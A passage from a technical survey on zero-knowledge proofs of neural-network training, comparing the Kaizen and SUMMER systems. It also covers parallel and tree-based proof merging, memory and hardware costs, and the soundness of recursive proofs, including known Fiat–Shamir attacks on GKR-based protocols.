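Inference only moves forward, so a prover can discard the values from each position after linking it to the next. In training, the prover can't do this because the backward pass needs the same hidden states again in reverse order. In the example, the contributions from positions 3 and 2 use $h_2$ and $h_1$, respectively. SUMMER's proof of an iteration covers the forward pass, BPTT and the parameter update, and its recursion makes the final proof independent of the number of iterations.

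The trainer has to compute the positions in order, but a sumcheck prover can prove them together because all the hidden states are known by the time proving starts. The prover can stack them as the rows of one matrix. For example, 16 sequences with 64 positions each give 1,024 rows. If the hidden state has 1,024 entries, multiplying this matrix by $W_h$ takes about 1.07 billion multiplications, while the three matrices in the product have about 3.1 million entries in total.

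That is 341 multiplications per entry, compared with 15 in the earlier fully connected layer with a batch of 16. Sumcheck suits recurrent networks well because its extra work depends on the number of entries. The prover must also show that each row of inputs matches the hidden state from the previous position.

### Lookups for tanh and softmax

Tanh has no simple formula in field arithmetic. Neither does *softmax*, which turns the network's outputs into probabilities for the next character. Li and Fan handle both with LogUp, a lookup argument. For tanh, the public table can list every possible fixed-point input next to its output. With 16-bit inputs, the table has 65,536 rows.

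Let $a_1, \dots, a_n$ be the values to look up, $t_1, \dots, t_N$ the table entries, and $m_j$ the committed count for entry $t_j$. The verifier picks a random $X$, and the prover shows that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{X + a_i} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{m_j}{X + t_j}$$

Suppose the table contains 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the values are 1, 3 and 1. The counts are then 0, 2, 0 and 1. With arithmetic modulo 101 and $X = 2$, the left-hand side is 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/3, or 34 + 81 + 34, which is 48 modulo 101. The right-hand side is 2/3 + 1/5, which is also 48.

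If the prover replaces the last value with 5, the left-hand side gains a term $1/(X+5)$. No table entry can produce that term, so the two sides are different functions of $X$ and agree at only a few points.

Each row of a tanh table pairs an input with its output, so the prover first turns the pair into one number by adding a random multiple of the output to the input. If inputs and outputs were checked separately, a prover could combine a genuine input with the output from another row. Li and Fan's system also has a batched interface for LogUp, which is useful because an RNN applies tanh to every entry of the hidden state at every position. For 16 sequences of 64 positions and a hidden state of 1,024 entries, each training step needs over a million lookups.

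The backward pass needs fewer lookups. The derivative of tanh is $1 - h_t^2$, which the prover can compute from the hidden state it already has. With the usual loss for predicting characters, the gradient at the softmax is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. Both formulas need only multiplication, subtraction and rounding.

### SUMMER's final proof and test

SUMMER combines Merkle trees with recursive composition of the sumcheck and lookup proofs. The trees can account for only a small part of the 165 kB final proof. In a tree with 10,000 leaves, the path from one leaf to the root has 14 hashes, which take up 448 bytes at 32 bytes each.

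The test network, Mini-Char-RNN, has 12 million parameters. Proving took 70.1 seconds per iteration, and verification took 20 milliseconds. Li and Fan report that the prover was 8.5 times as fast and 11.6 times as memory-efficient as their IVC baseline. The baseline would therefore need about 10 minutes per iteration.

### Comparing the two sets of figures

| | Kaizen | SUMMER |
|---|---|---|
| Network | VGG-11, convolutional | Mini-Char-RNN, recurrent |
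| Parameters | 10 million | 12 million |
| Proving time per iteration | 22 minutes | 70.1 seconds |
| Speed relative to baseline | 43 times as fast | 8.5 times as fast |
| Baseline's time per iteration, calculated from the speed-up | 15.8 hours | 9.9 minutes |
| Memory relative to baseline | At least 224 times less | 11.6 times less |
| Proof size | 1.36 MB | 165 kB |
| Verification time | 103 ms | 20 ms |

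Networks with similar numbers of parameters can require very different amounts of arithmetic, so SUMMER's apparent speedup of almost 19 times over Kaizen, on a slightly larger network, may be misleading. Under the earlier assumptions about VGG-11, the forward pass for 16 images takes about 2.4 billion multiplications.

The number of multiplications for the recurrent network depends on the batch size and sequence length, which are missing from SUMMER's headline results. If the network uses every weight at every position, one sequence of 25 characters takes 300 million multiplications, and a batch of 16 sequences of 64 characters takes about 12.3 billion. SUMMER might therefore have proved an eighth as much matrix arithmetic as Kaizen, or five times as much.

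Sun and colleagues report that their prover, also tested on 10 million parameters, takes less than a second per update, while Peng and colleagues report tens of seconds for the same prover. Both times are far below Kaizen's 22 minutes, but the prover doesn't link the training steps recursively, and it was tested on a different kind of network.

The speed-ups are not directly comparable because Kaizen's baseline would take about 95 times as long per iteration as SUMMER's. SUMMER's baseline is even faster on its own network than Kaizen is on VGG-11. Neither Kaizen's larger speed-up nor SUMMER's shorter proving time shows which system is better. Core count and memory also affect both results. A fair comparison would need both systems to prove the same network, with the same batch, on the same machine.

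The proof sizes are easier to interpret, because a verifier has to download the proof whatever network was trained. Proof size also depends more on the proof system than on the model. Abdolmaleki and colleagues report proofs of 3 to 4 kB and verification in 2 to 5 milliseconds for VeriDP, which, like Kaizen, combines GKR-style proofs with IVC. Kaizen's proof is 1.36 MB, about 400 times as large but still smaller than a typical photograph. For most verifiers, this difference matters much less than the proving time.

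### Ten thousand iterations

At the measured rates, proving 10,000 iterations one after another would take Kaizen about 153 days and SUMMER about 8 days. With Liang and colleagues' figure of 15 minutes per iteration, Kaizen would need about 104 days. Multiplying the time for one iteration by 10,000 is reasonable because the work of linking a step doesn't grow with the number of earlier steps. But it assumes the machine runs without interruption and every iteration takes as long as the one tested.

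To finish 10,000 iterations in one day, a system would have to prove each in 8.64 seconds. Kaizen would have to be about 153 times as fast as it is now, and SUMMER about 8 times as fast. Proving several steps in parallel could reduce the elapsed time, but not the total computation.

Ten thousand iterations is also a short run. At 16 images per batch, it covers 160,000 images, or just over three passes through CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 training images. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* trains ResNet-50 on the same dataset for 100 passes. At 16 images per batch, that would be 312,500 iterations, and Kaizen would need about 13 years to prove them. In 90 days, it could prove about 5,900 iterations.

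Methods with weaker guarantees are much faster. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training*, an auditor repeats the training and copies the trainer's rounding decisions wherever two graphics processors might round differently. For VGG-11 with a batch size of 16, training and auditing together take 6 seconds per iteration, or about 17 hours for 10,000 iterations. The trainer must store 1.2 MB of records per iteration, or 12 GB in total. The auditor also needs the training data, and the client must trust that at least one auditor is honest.

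Another option is to keep the cryptographic proof but give up its constant size. Confidential-DPproof proves an entire run of differentially private training, which adds noise to the gradients to protect individual records. Liang and colleagues put its proving time on CIFAR-10 at around 100 hours. According to Abdolmaleki and colleagues, its proof size and verification time grow with the number of iterations, and only a designated auditor can check the result. Its model and training procedure differ from Kaizen's, so we can't tell how much of the reduction in proving time comes from dropping recursion.

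Trainers without suitable hardware may eventually be able to outsource most of the proving. Abbaszadeh, whose dissertation begins with proofs of training, also introduces *server-aided* SNARKs, which let a prover give most of the work to an untrusted server that learns nothing about the witness, the statement or the finished proof. The technique has been applied to several widely used SNARKs. A version for Kaizen would let a trainer rent faster machines without revealing the training data to their owner. Someone would still have to pay for 22 minutes of proving per iteration, or the equivalent on faster hardware.

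## Managing memory, latency and parallel proving

Proving 10,000 Kaizen iterations one after another takes about 153 days. A trainer with many machines can finish sooner, because most of the proving does not have to happen in order. There are four quantities to consider, and reducing one often increases another:

- *Peak memory* is the most memory that any one machine needs.
- *Total work* is the proving time added up over all machines.
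- *Delay* is the time between the end of training and the finished proof.
- *Checkpoint storage* is the disk space for saved states, from which a prover can repeat part of the training.

The trainer can prove the whole run as one large circuit. They can also build a *chain*, in which each new proof links to the one before it, or a *tree*, in which different machines prove different parts of the run and then merge their proofs in pairs.

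Let $N$ be the number of training steps and $k$ the number of steps that each proof covers before any linking. Proving one step's arithmetic takes time $S$ and memory $m$. Linking a proof to the previous one in a chain takes time $R$, and merging two proofs in a tree takes time $G$. Training takes time $t$ per step, a saved state is $c$ bytes, and the tree uses $P$ machines.

| | One large circuit | Chain on one machine | Tree on $P$ machines |
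|---|---|---|---|
| Peak memory | $Nm$ | $km$ | $km$ on each |
| Total work | $NS$ | $N(S + R/k)$ | $NS + (N/k - 1)\,G$ |
| Delay | $NS$ | $N(S + R/k - t)$ | $\frac{NS}{P} + \left(\frac{N}{kP} - 1\right)G + G\log_2 P$ |
| Checkpoint storage | $c$ | $c$ | $Pc$ |

The memory formulas leave out the memory for linking and merging. The chain's delay includes $-t$ because proving can start while training is running. In the tree, each machine first proves and merges its own share of the steps, and the $P$ results then merge in about $\log_2 P$ rounds. The storage formulas assume that a prover can repeat the training exactly from a saved state. If it can't, the trainer has to save the state before every step, which takes $Nc$ of storage.

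Proving the whole run as one large circuit takes the least total work, but the memory required grows with the length of the run. Jolt has this problem with ordinary programs. According to *NeutronNova*, the available memory limits how many processor cycles Jolt can prove.

### How many steps to prove at once

Suppose proving a step takes 60 seconds and linking takes 30 seconds. With one step per proof, each step takes 60 + 30 = 90 seconds of work. With ten steps per proof, the ten steps share one link, so each takes 60 + 30/10 = 63 seconds. For 10,000 steps, the total falls from 10.4 days to 7.3 days.

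Memory grows in proportion to $k$. If each step needs 1 GB, ten steps need 10 GB. Going from 10 steps to 100 would save only another 7.5 hours over the whole run, but would take 100 GB. A trainer who wants linking to add at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ to the work can use

$$k = \frac{R}{\varepsilon S}$$

For 5%, this gives $k = 30/(0.05 \times 60) = 10$. When linking takes very little work compared with the step, as with Nova and a step of 100 million constraints, $k = 1$ is enough.

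When even a single step doesn't fit in memory, the trainer can split it into pieces, such as one layer at a time. The formula still applies, with $k$ below 1. Splitting each step into ten pieces makes $k = 0.1$ and gives $60 + 30/0.1 = 360$ seconds of work per step, because every piece needs its own link. The state between pieces must also include commitments to the activations or gradients that the next piece uses.

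IVC normally repeats a single function, but the pieces of a training step do different things. *Mangrove* (Nguyen, Datta et al., 2024) describes a compiler that turns any efficient computation into a sequence of identical simple steps, which suits folding. *Nexus 1.0* (Marin, Abdalla et al., 2024) splits the execution of ordinary programs into small pieces and reports that its provers can work with as little as 1 GB of memory. For the eight-layer example network, Nova's running witness alone takes about 6 GB if each piece is a whole training step.

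Folding also needs memory for both the running claim and the new one. *Memory consumption in folded Honk*, a post on the forum of the blockchain project Aztec, estimates that this more than doubles the prover's memory. For a circuit of $2^{20}$ gates, the running claim takes 416 MB, 12 times as much as the same data before folding. Part of that data describes the circuit, and the prover has to fold that part when claims come from different circuits. A training run uses the same circuit at every step, so the prover only has to fold the witness.

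### Which work can run in parallel

Training steps have to run in order, but once the trainer has saved the states, the steps can be proved in any order. A proof of step 7,000 needs the state before that step, the batch and the state after it, but not the proof of step 6,999. With 10,000 machines, a trainer could prove all the steps of a 10,000-step run at the same time.

In a chain, only the linking has to happen in order, because each link uses the result of the previous one. With the figures above, 10,000 machines would finish the step proofs in one minute, but the 10,000 links would then take three and a half days, and extra machines would not shorten this. If each proof covered ten steps, the step proofs would take ten minutes, but there would be only 1,000 links, which would take 8.3 hours.

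Machines that prove neighbouring steps have to use the same commitment to the parameters that one step outputs and the next takes as input. Many commitments include a random factor that hides the committed values, so if each machine chooses its own factor, their commitments to the same parameters will differ and their proofs will not link. The trainer can avoid this by computing each shared commitment once and sending it, with its random factor, to both machines.

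Proving steps in parallel and then linking them in order works for systems such as Kaizen, where the prover finishes each step's proof before linking it. Nova's prover can commit to most of the witness in advance, but each cross term depends on the running claim, so it has to compute and commit to the cross terms in order.

Several machines can split the work of computing a single commitment, because the commitment is a long sum. Marin and colleagues' proving network includes machines that do only this. Each machine must receive the numbers it commits to, which in training include private data and gradients. A trainer with confidential data should therefore use only machines they trust.

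### Merging proofs in a tree

A proof tree avoids a long sequential chain by merging proofs of adjacent parts of the training run. *NeutronNova* notes that the work of merging two proofs does not depend on how many steps they cover.

If each proof covers one training step, a 10,000-step run starts with 10,000 proofs. Merging them in pairs leaves 5,000, then 2,500, and so on, until one remains after 14 levels. Each merge reduces the number of proofs by one, so the run needs 9,999 merges in total. Merges on the same level don't depend on each other and can run in parallel.

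A merge takes more work than a link in a chain. In Nova, a link folds the latest claim into the running claim. In a tree, each of the two proofs has its own latest claim and its own running claim, so a merge has four claims to combine. In Marin and colleagues' parallel version of Nova, it takes three folds:

1. Fold the left proof's latest claim into its running claim.
2. Do the same for the right proof.
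3. Fold the two running claims together.

The implementation's linking circuit has about 200,000 constraints, compared with 50,000 for a chain. Each merge also performs one training step. If the left proof covers steps 1 to 3 and the right proof covers steps 5 to 7, the merge performs step 4 and produces a proof of all seven. The proof tree for a 10,000-step run therefore has 10,000 nodes, about half of them leaves, and still has 14 levels.

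For large training steps, the extra folds add very little work. Leaves don't fold anything, so the average is 1.5 folds per step. A third of these folds fold a leaf's claim into an empty running claim, where the cross term is zero, so the average is about one cross term to compute per step, the same as in a chain. The larger linking circuit adds 0.2% to a step of 100 million constraints, but it would account for almost all the work in a step of 60 constraints.

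To compare the arrangements when linking is slow, suppose a merge takes 120 seconds, four times as long as a link, and the tree uses 100 machines.

| Arrangement for 10,000 steps | Memory per machine | Total work | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large circuit | 10 TB | 6.9 days | 6.9 days |
| Chain, $k = 1$ | 1 GB | 10.4 days | 10.4 days |
| Chain, $k = 10$ | 10 GB | 7.3 days | 7.3 days |
| Tree, $k = 1$ | 1 GB | 20.8 days | 5.2 hours |
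| Tree, $k = 10$ | 10 GB | 8.3 days | 2.2 hours |
| 100 chains merged in a tree, $k = 1$ | 1 GB | 10.6 days | 2.7 hours |

The last arrangement needs only slightly more work than a single chain but finishes about 90 times sooner. Each machine builds a chain of 100 steps, and combining the 100 finished chains takes 99 merges. With full recursion, the trainer can use one circuit for the links and another for the merges. Using two circuits is harder with folding, because claims about different circuits need separate running claims. Marin and colleagues leave trees with several step functions to later work.

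Adding more machines eventually does little to reduce the delay. With 10,000 machines and one step per proof, the delay is 29 minutes, the time needed to prove one step and do 14 merges. Using only 1,000 machines, with ten steps per proof, raises it to 30 minutes, the time needed to prove ten steps and do ten merges.

Merging more proofs at once makes the tree shallower. Marin and colleagues also describe a tree based on HyperNova in which each merge can take any fixed number of proofs. Merging 10,000 proofs eight at a time would take five levels, compared with 14 for two at a time. But each merge would then fold 16 claims, which by *NeutronNova*'s count takes 15 point multiplications in HyperNova's linking circuit, compared with three for a merge of two proofs.

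The gain from parallel merging can vary widely. In Chen and colleagues' tests of ZKTorch, parallel merging made proving 6.2 times as fast for GPT-J inference but only 1.3 times as fast for BERT inference. Given these speedups, sequential merging must have taken at least 84% of the original proving time for GPT-J, but may have taken as little as 21% for BERT.

### Keeping pace with training

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* reports that Kaizen takes 22 minutes to prove one training step. If the step itself takes 0.1 seconds, the trainer completes 13,200 steps in that time, so keeping pace would take about 13,200 machines, each as fast as the one in Kaizen's test. At Li and Fan's 70.1 seconds per iteration, SUMMER would need about 700 machines for the same training speed.

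This assumes that linking the proofs keeps pace too. The links in a chain have to be made in order, so each can take no more than 0.1 seconds per training step it covers. If a link takes 30 seconds, each proof has to cover at least 300 steps. A tree avoids this limit because many merges can run at once.

A short run ends before it needs 13,200 machines. Training for 10,000 steps takes 17 minutes, so it finishes before the first proof does. The step proofs would take about 3.7 hours on 1,000 machines or about a day and a half on 100, plus any time for merging. The total work is 153 days of machine time in both cases.

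Generating proofs as fast as training proceeds is useful mainly when someone has to act on them during training, for instance an auditor who can stop the run. Otherwise the trainer can use fewer machines and wait longer for the proofs.

Waiting until the end also makes it possible to check conditions that involve the whole run. *Stackproofs* (Eagen, Gabizon and colleagues, 2024) describes a proof system for computations that finish before proving begins. The prover shows that each step follows from the previous one, and then that small pieces of data from all the steps are consistent. It needs enough memory for one step and those small pieces, and reads the rest in sequence. Eagen and colleagues designed the system for private blockchain contracts, but a trainer could use the same approach to show that every record appeared exactly once in a pass over the dataset. For 10,000 batches of 16,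 the small pieces would be 160,000 record numbers.

### Saving and replaying states

A saved state for a 10-million-parameter network trained with AdamW contains 30 million values, which take 120 MB at four bytes each. Saving the state before each of 10,000 steps would take 1.2 TB.

The trainer can save far fewer states, because a prover has to repeat each step anyway to get the activations and gradients, so it can start from one saved state and work forward. With 100 machines, the trainer needs only 100 saved states, or 12 GB. The batches need no extra storage if the prover can work them out from the seed and the step counter.

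For the largest models, even a few saved states take up a lot of space. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that the weights of a model with 405 billion parameters take about 810 GB, so saving them at 100 consecutive steps takes 81 TB, and saving them at 10,000 steps would take 8.1 PB. These figures assume two bytes per weight and exclude AdamW's running averages, which at four bytes per value would add 3.2 TB to every saved state.

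Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose keeping only the most recent weights at every step. To check an older step, the trainer would rerun training from an earlier, more complete checkpoint. The replay has to match the original run bit for bit, because a single different bit changes the commitment. Graphics processors don't guarantee this by default, because the order in which they add floating-point numbers can vary between runs, and rounding makes the result depend on that order.

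Making training deterministic slowed it by 1.6–8.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight processors. The slowdown could be much greater when several processors share each matrix product, because the existing deterministic settings for the communication this requires lose 64–89% of the bandwidth. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest writing new communication code to avoid this loss. They estimate a total training overhead of 2–10% at 405 billion parameters, but have not measured it. Fixed-point training avoids the problem because integer addition gives the same result in any order.

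### Hardware acceleration

Faster hardware reduces proving time, but the gain depends on how much of the proof it accelerates. Hirner and colleagues built an accelerator for Orion's polynomial commitments on an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip. It commits to a polynomial with $2^{24}$ coefficients in 48 milliseconds, compared with 13.8 seconds for software on a 128-core processor.

Much of this gain comes from using less memory. Orion's error-correcting code uses large random graphs, which take up several gigabytes in the software version. The accelerator instead generates the graphs from a few 64-bit seeds as needed. Encoding still takes about 95% of the accelerator's time because it reads from scattered memory locations. More computing units would speed up the hashing but not the encoding.

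For Kaizen's proof of AlexNet training with a batch size of 16, the results are as follows.

| | Software only (seconds) | With accelerator (seconds) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 233.7 | 0.67 | 347 times |
| Everything else | 240.7 | 240.7 | None |
| Whole proof | 474.4 | 241.4 | About 2 times |

The 241.4 seconds is the software's measured total time, with its commitment time replaced by the accelerator's measured time. A complete run on the combined hardware could take longer, for instance if moving data between the processor and the accelerator adds time.

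Commitments now take 0.3% of the proving time, so any further gain has to come from the rest of the proof. Making the rest ten times as fast would reduce proving time to about 25 seconds, 19 times as fast as the original software. If each training step takes 0.1 seconds, a trainer would need 4,744 machines to prove steps as fast as they run with the original software, 2,414 with the commitment accelerator, and about 250 if the rest of the proof were also ten times as fast.

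### Provers that need little memory

*Prover space control*, a page in a16z crypto's Jolt documentation, describes another way to save memory besides splitting a computation into pieces and linking their proofs. This approach, called a *streaming prover*, needs no recursion. It proves the whole computation at once, but processes the data in sequence instead of holding it all in memory.

Sumcheck is well suited to this. In the earlier example, the prover halved each table by combining its first half with its second half, so the two entries of a pair could be far apart on a disk. If the prover fixes the last variable first, the two entries are adjacent. With the weights (1, 3, 2, 5) and a random value of 2, the first pair gives $-1 \times 1 + 2 \times 3 = 5$ and the second gives $-1 \times 2 + 2 \times 5 = 8$. The prover can read the table in order and write the new table, (5, 8), as it goes.

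*Scribe*, by Baweja, Mishra and colleagues, uses this kind of sequential reading and writing throughout a complete SNARK. It stores intermediate tables on disk, whereas earlier streaming provers could only reread their input and had to recompute those tables repeatedly. On a 12-core server, Scribe proved a circuit of $2^{28}$ gates (about 268 million) in an hour and a half, using less than 750 MB of memory and 145 GB of disk space.

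At sizes where both could run, Scribe took 1.1 to 1.2 times as long as HyperPlonk, the SNARK it is based on, which keeps everything in memory. Scribe was 10.5 times as fast as Gemini, an earlier low-memory prover. With a much slower disk, it took up to three times as long as HyperPlonk. On a phone with 6 GB of memory, Baweja and colleagues used Scribe to prove a circuit of $2^{24}$ gates, 32 times the size at which HyperPlonk ran out of memory.

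*Sluice* (Lee, Kim and Oh, 2026) applies the same approach to Groth16, a pairing-based SNARK with 128-byte proofs. For a problem of size $2^{23}$, its prover ran within an 8 GB memory limit, whereas the standard prover failed at 12 GB and needed 16 GB. Sluice takes longer than the standard prover and moves more data to and from disk. Its low-memory guarantee covers only the proving stage, which begins after another program has written the witness and other inputs to disk.

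These results were measured, but other low-memory provers exist only in theory. Nye (2025) proves in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Sublinear Space* that a prover's memory can grow with roughly the square root of the computation's length. The prover works on one block at a time and adds the blocks' commitments together, using a homomorphic scheme such as KZG. For a computation of $10^{12}$ steps, each block would have about a million steps. The theorem doesn't establish how long a working prover would take. Mangrove's memory grows even more slowly, with the logarithm of the computation's length, but Baweja and colleagues note that it has no implementation.

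A streaming prover removes the memory limit on proving the whole run as one circuit, but proving time and disk space still grow with the length of the run. For the eight-layer example network, 10,000 training steps need about 960 billion gates for the matrix products alone. At Scribe's measured rates, proving them would take about 224 days and 460 TB of disk space. Folding the same products with Nova would take about 11 days and use a few gigabytes.

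Streaming could be more useful within a chain or tree of proofs. If the disk holds most of the prover's data, each proof can cover more training steps before memory runs out, so the run needs fewer proofs.

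## Checking that the combined proof is sound

A verifier who accepts one proof of 10,000 training steps never sees the steps separately, so a single fault in the linking can make the proof worthless for the whole run. Assuming the state contains every field it needs, an auditor can check the rest in this order:

1. Add up the soundness error over the run, using the parameters in the code.
2. Find out which theorem, if any, covers a chain of that length.
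3. Find out which hash function supplies the challenges, and how the system proves the circuit that recomputes them.
4. Try to make the verifier accept altered proofs.

### The error budget

Suppose a false claim about one training step passes with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Over $T$ steps, the probability that any false claim passes is at most $T\varepsilon$, whether or not the failures are independent. With $\varepsilon = 2^{-100}$, this bound is about $2^{-87}$ for 10,000 steps and $2^{-80}$ for a million.

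The error for one step is itself a sum over the parts of the proof. For the eight-layer example network, a budget might look like this:

| Part of the proof | Error per step | Error over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One Nova fold, 255-bit field | $2^{-253}$ | $2^{-240}$ |
| 167 sumcheck rounds of degree 2, 128-bit field | $2^{-120}$ | $2^{-106}$ |
| Hash-based opening proofs, set to 100 bits | $2^{-100}$ | $2^{-87}$ |
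| Total | about $2^{-100}$ | about $2^{-87}$ |

The largest entry determines the total. Here a larger field would achieve nothing, whereas checking more columns in each opening proof would help.

These figures assume the prover gets one attempt at each step. Under the Fiat–Shamir transform, a dishonest prover can change a message, compute the new hash and try again in private. Someone who computes $2^{60}$ hashes gets roughly $2^{60}$ attempts, which raises the chance of success to about $2^{60} \times 2^{-100} = 2^{-40}$. The number of training steps then hardly matters, because the attacker's hashing limits the total number of attempts across all steps. To keep the chance at $2^{-40}$ against an attacker who computes $2^{80}$ hashes, the designer needs $\varepsilon = 2^{-120}$.

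An auditor should ask for an error budget that states the assumed limit on the attacker's computation. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a system for proving language-model inference, gives an error budget for its extractor. The budget lists the events that would make extraction fail, such as two hash calls returning the same output, and bounds their total probability by $2^{-86}$. The formula for this bound implies that the attacker is limited to about $2^{80}$ hash calls.

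### Why extraction can take exponentially long

To show that the trainer had all 10,000 batches, the security proof for recursion uses a series of extractors to recover the witness for each step in turn, back to step 1. Each new extractor works on a prover that includes all the extractors already run, so the running time compounds.

*Security Bounds for Proof-Carrying Data from Straightline Extractors* (Chiesa, Guan and colleagues, 2023) describes this growth for general SNARKs. If a prover of size $n$ needs an extractor of size $n^c$, then $d$ levels need an extractor of size about $n^{c^d}$. For a prover of a million operations (about $2^{20}$) and $c = 2$, that is $2^{40}$ after one level, $2^{80}$ after two and $2^{160}$ after three. Theorems based on this argument therefore cover only a constant number of levels. The exponent $c$ is also often unknown, because the theorem assumes that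 an extractor exists instead of constructing one.

With folding, the extractor's running time grows more slowly, but still too fast for a long chain. Nova's extractor reruns the prover with different challenges, and Lee and Seo show in *On the Security of Nova Recursive Proof System* that its running time at least doubles with every step. After 128 steps it exceeds $2^{128}$ operations. That breaks the security proof, which turns any method of forging a proof into an algorithm for computing discrete logarithms. An algorithm that takes $2^{128}$ operations doesn't contradict the assumption that discrete logarithms are hard to compute, since an attacker with that much time could compute them directly.

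Merging the steps in a tree reduces the depth from 10,000 to 14. If each level doubled the extractor's running time, extraction would take about 16,000 times as long as for a single proof. This would lose 14 bits of security, but the theorem would still be usable. Fourteen levels would still be far too many if each one squared the running time.

### A missing proof and a known attack

A missing security proof does not mean that an attack exists. Lee and Seo know of no attack that exploits the length of a Nova chain. But they also show that a theorem about short chains says little about long ones, by designing a variant called Ephemeral-Nova that is provably secure for a logarithmic number of steps and forgeable after a larger number. They add a redundant calculation to the linking circuit:

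$$Y_{n+1} = Y_n^{2\alpha} \cdot A_n \bmod q, \qquad Y_0 = 1$$

where $q = 2^k\alpha + 1$ is prime and $\alpha$ is odd. As long as every $A_n$ is 1, $Y$ stays at 1, so $Y$ seems to be a reliable record of whether any $A_n$ was different. Take $q = 13$, $\alpha = 3$ and $k = 2$. If $A_0 = 2$ and all later values are 1, then $Y_1 = 2$, $Y_2 = 12$ and $Y_3 = 1$, and the record looks clean again. In the real construction $k$ is at least the security level, for example 128, so the record lasts through any chain the theorem covers and fails later.

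An auditor should compare the linking circuit with its published specification and ask why anything extra is there, even if it looks harmless. If no theorem covers the length of the chain, the auditor can still accept the proof, but should state the missing theorem as an assumption. A known attack on the software that produced the proof is a reason to reject the proof.

### Analyses that cover 10,000 steps

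*When Can We Incrementally Prove Computations of Arbitrary Depth?* (Campanelli, Fiore and Pancholi, 2025) reports that most IVC schemes have security proofs only for constant depth, and that arguments for their security on longer computations rely on heuristic assumptions. Several newer analyses cover greater depths by avoiding repeated runs of the prover.

For Nova itself, Lee and Seo use the *algebraic group model*, which assumes that an attacker who outputs a curve point also reveals how they computed it from the points they were given. The extractor can then read the committed values from that explanation. Their theorem covers any polynomial number of steps, including 10,000, but it also needs a new assumption about the hash function.

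Chiesa, Guan and colleagues use *straightline* extractors, which look only at the list of hash calls the prover made. For instance, a prover who builds a Merkle tree has to hash the data, so the data appear in the list. Earlier analyses of such schemes bounded the error for $N$ steps by $N\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the error of one proof against an attacker with a given number of hash calls. Chiesa and colleagues reduce this to $\kappa$, with no limit on the number of steps. The bound holds because a prover who defeats the extractor somewhere in a chain can run the extractor, find the proof where it fails, and present that proof alone. With $\kappa = 2^{-100}$, the bound for 10,000 steps improves from about $2^{-87}$ to $2^{-100}$.

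For the hash-based systems in use, this is only a guide to choosing parameters. The theorem applies only to proof systems that can prove statements about calls to an idealised hash function, and ordinary hash-based SNARKs cannot. Chiesa and colleagues therefore analyse a version with long proofs that list the hash calls for the verifier to check, and conjecture that the real system is no easier to attack.

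*IVC in the Open-and-sign Random Oracle Model* (Maller, Mohnblatt and Zapico, 2025) has the idealised hash function sign its answers, so a circuit can efficiently verify a call to it. IVC can then be proved secure for a polynomial number of steps, but the model is harder to realise than an ordinary random oracle.

Datta and colleagues (CRYPTO 2025) avoid idealised models. Full extraction is impossible under standard assumptions, so they use a weaker kind. When two proofs merge, the extractor can recover either the left or the right one, but not both. If the claim about 10,000 steps is false, at least one of its halves is false, so a prover who cheats with probability $\epsilon$ produces a proof of a particular false half with probability at least $\epsilon/2$. After 14 levels, the probability of finding a proof of a false claim about a single step is still at least $\epsilon/16{,}384$, and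 such a proof would break the proof system for single steps.

The theorem establishes soundness but not knowledge soundness, so for committed data it shows only that some suitable dataset exists, a guarantee that *FlashProve-Next* calls "vacuous". The proof also grows with the size of the state. One version of the construction relies on program obfuscation, which is far too slow to use. In the version without it, the proof also grows with the size of each step's private input.

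*Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) offers a possible way around the existence problem. It constructs IVC from a standard lattice assumption for computations that query an outside source, which signs each answer. If a data owner signed every record, a trainer would have to forge a signature to use a false record. Training is deterministic once the seed is fixed and all the data come from the signed source. For deterministic computations with short queries and answers, the proof length grows only with the logarithm of the running time. But the theorems don't include zero knowledge, so this construction can't yet replace a private proof of training.

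| Analysis | Chain length covered | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive extraction, general SNARKs | Constant | An extractor exists for each prover |
| Recursive extraction, Nova | Logarithmic | Discrete logarithms; Fiat–Shamir heuristic |
| Lee and Seo, Nova | Polynomial | Algebraic group model; new hash property |
| Chiesa and colleagues, straightline extraction | Any | Idealised hash function |
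| Maller and colleagues | Polynomial | Idealised hash function that signs its answers |
| Datta and colleagues, soundness only | Polynomial | Subexponential hardness of standard assumptions |

### The hash function inside the circuit

A random oracle is a table of random answers, far too large to write down, so no circuit can compute it. But a linking circuit has to recompute the Fiat–Shamir challenges, which requires a concrete hash function. The security argument then treats the same function as a random table in one place and as a short program in another. According to Hall-Andersen and Nielsen, Valiant's original proof did this. Valiant acknowledged that the method was non-standard and conjectured that the standard one would not be enough. Datta and colleagues cite a later result that SNARKs in the random oracle model cannot be recursively composed.

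The auditor cannot close this theoretical gap, but can check that every challenge depends on everything the prover has fixed by that point. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) notes that some implementations leave the statement being proved out of the hash, which has led to real attacks.

In Nova, the hash must also include the commitment to the cross term $T$. Otherwise the toy run's prover could compute $r$ first and then choose the $T$ that makes the false gradient of −3 pass every time.

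### The 2025 attack on GKR-based proofs

Khovratovich and colleagues showed that even a correct use of Fiat–Shamir can fail in a standard protocol that combines GKR with a polynomial commitment to the witness. For any choice of hash function and commitment scheme, they construct a circuit and an accepted proof of a false statement about it. Earlier attacks of this kind needed artificial protocols or components, whereas variants of this protocol were already in use. Polyhedra, which develops the Expander prover, added countermeasures after the researchers reported the attack.

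The basic attack requires that the prover can choose the circuit, that the circuit is deep enough to compute both the commitment and the hash, and that the prover does not have to commit to the intermediate values. The circuit can then compute the challenge that is supposed to be unpredictable.

An extended version turns almost any circuit into another that computes the same function but has a hidden weakness that lets its designer prove a false output. Testing the circuit on sample inputs would not reveal this weakness, so an auditor should compile the circuit for the training step from the public specification instead of accepting one from the trainer.

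That precaution is not always enough. Khovratovich and colleagues also describe attacks on fixed circuits that run a program supplied as private input. A proof of training that hid the architecture by taking it as private input would be closer to these vulnerable circuits than one with a public architecture. Simple fixed circuits, such as those for lookup arguments, do not appear to be vulnerable.

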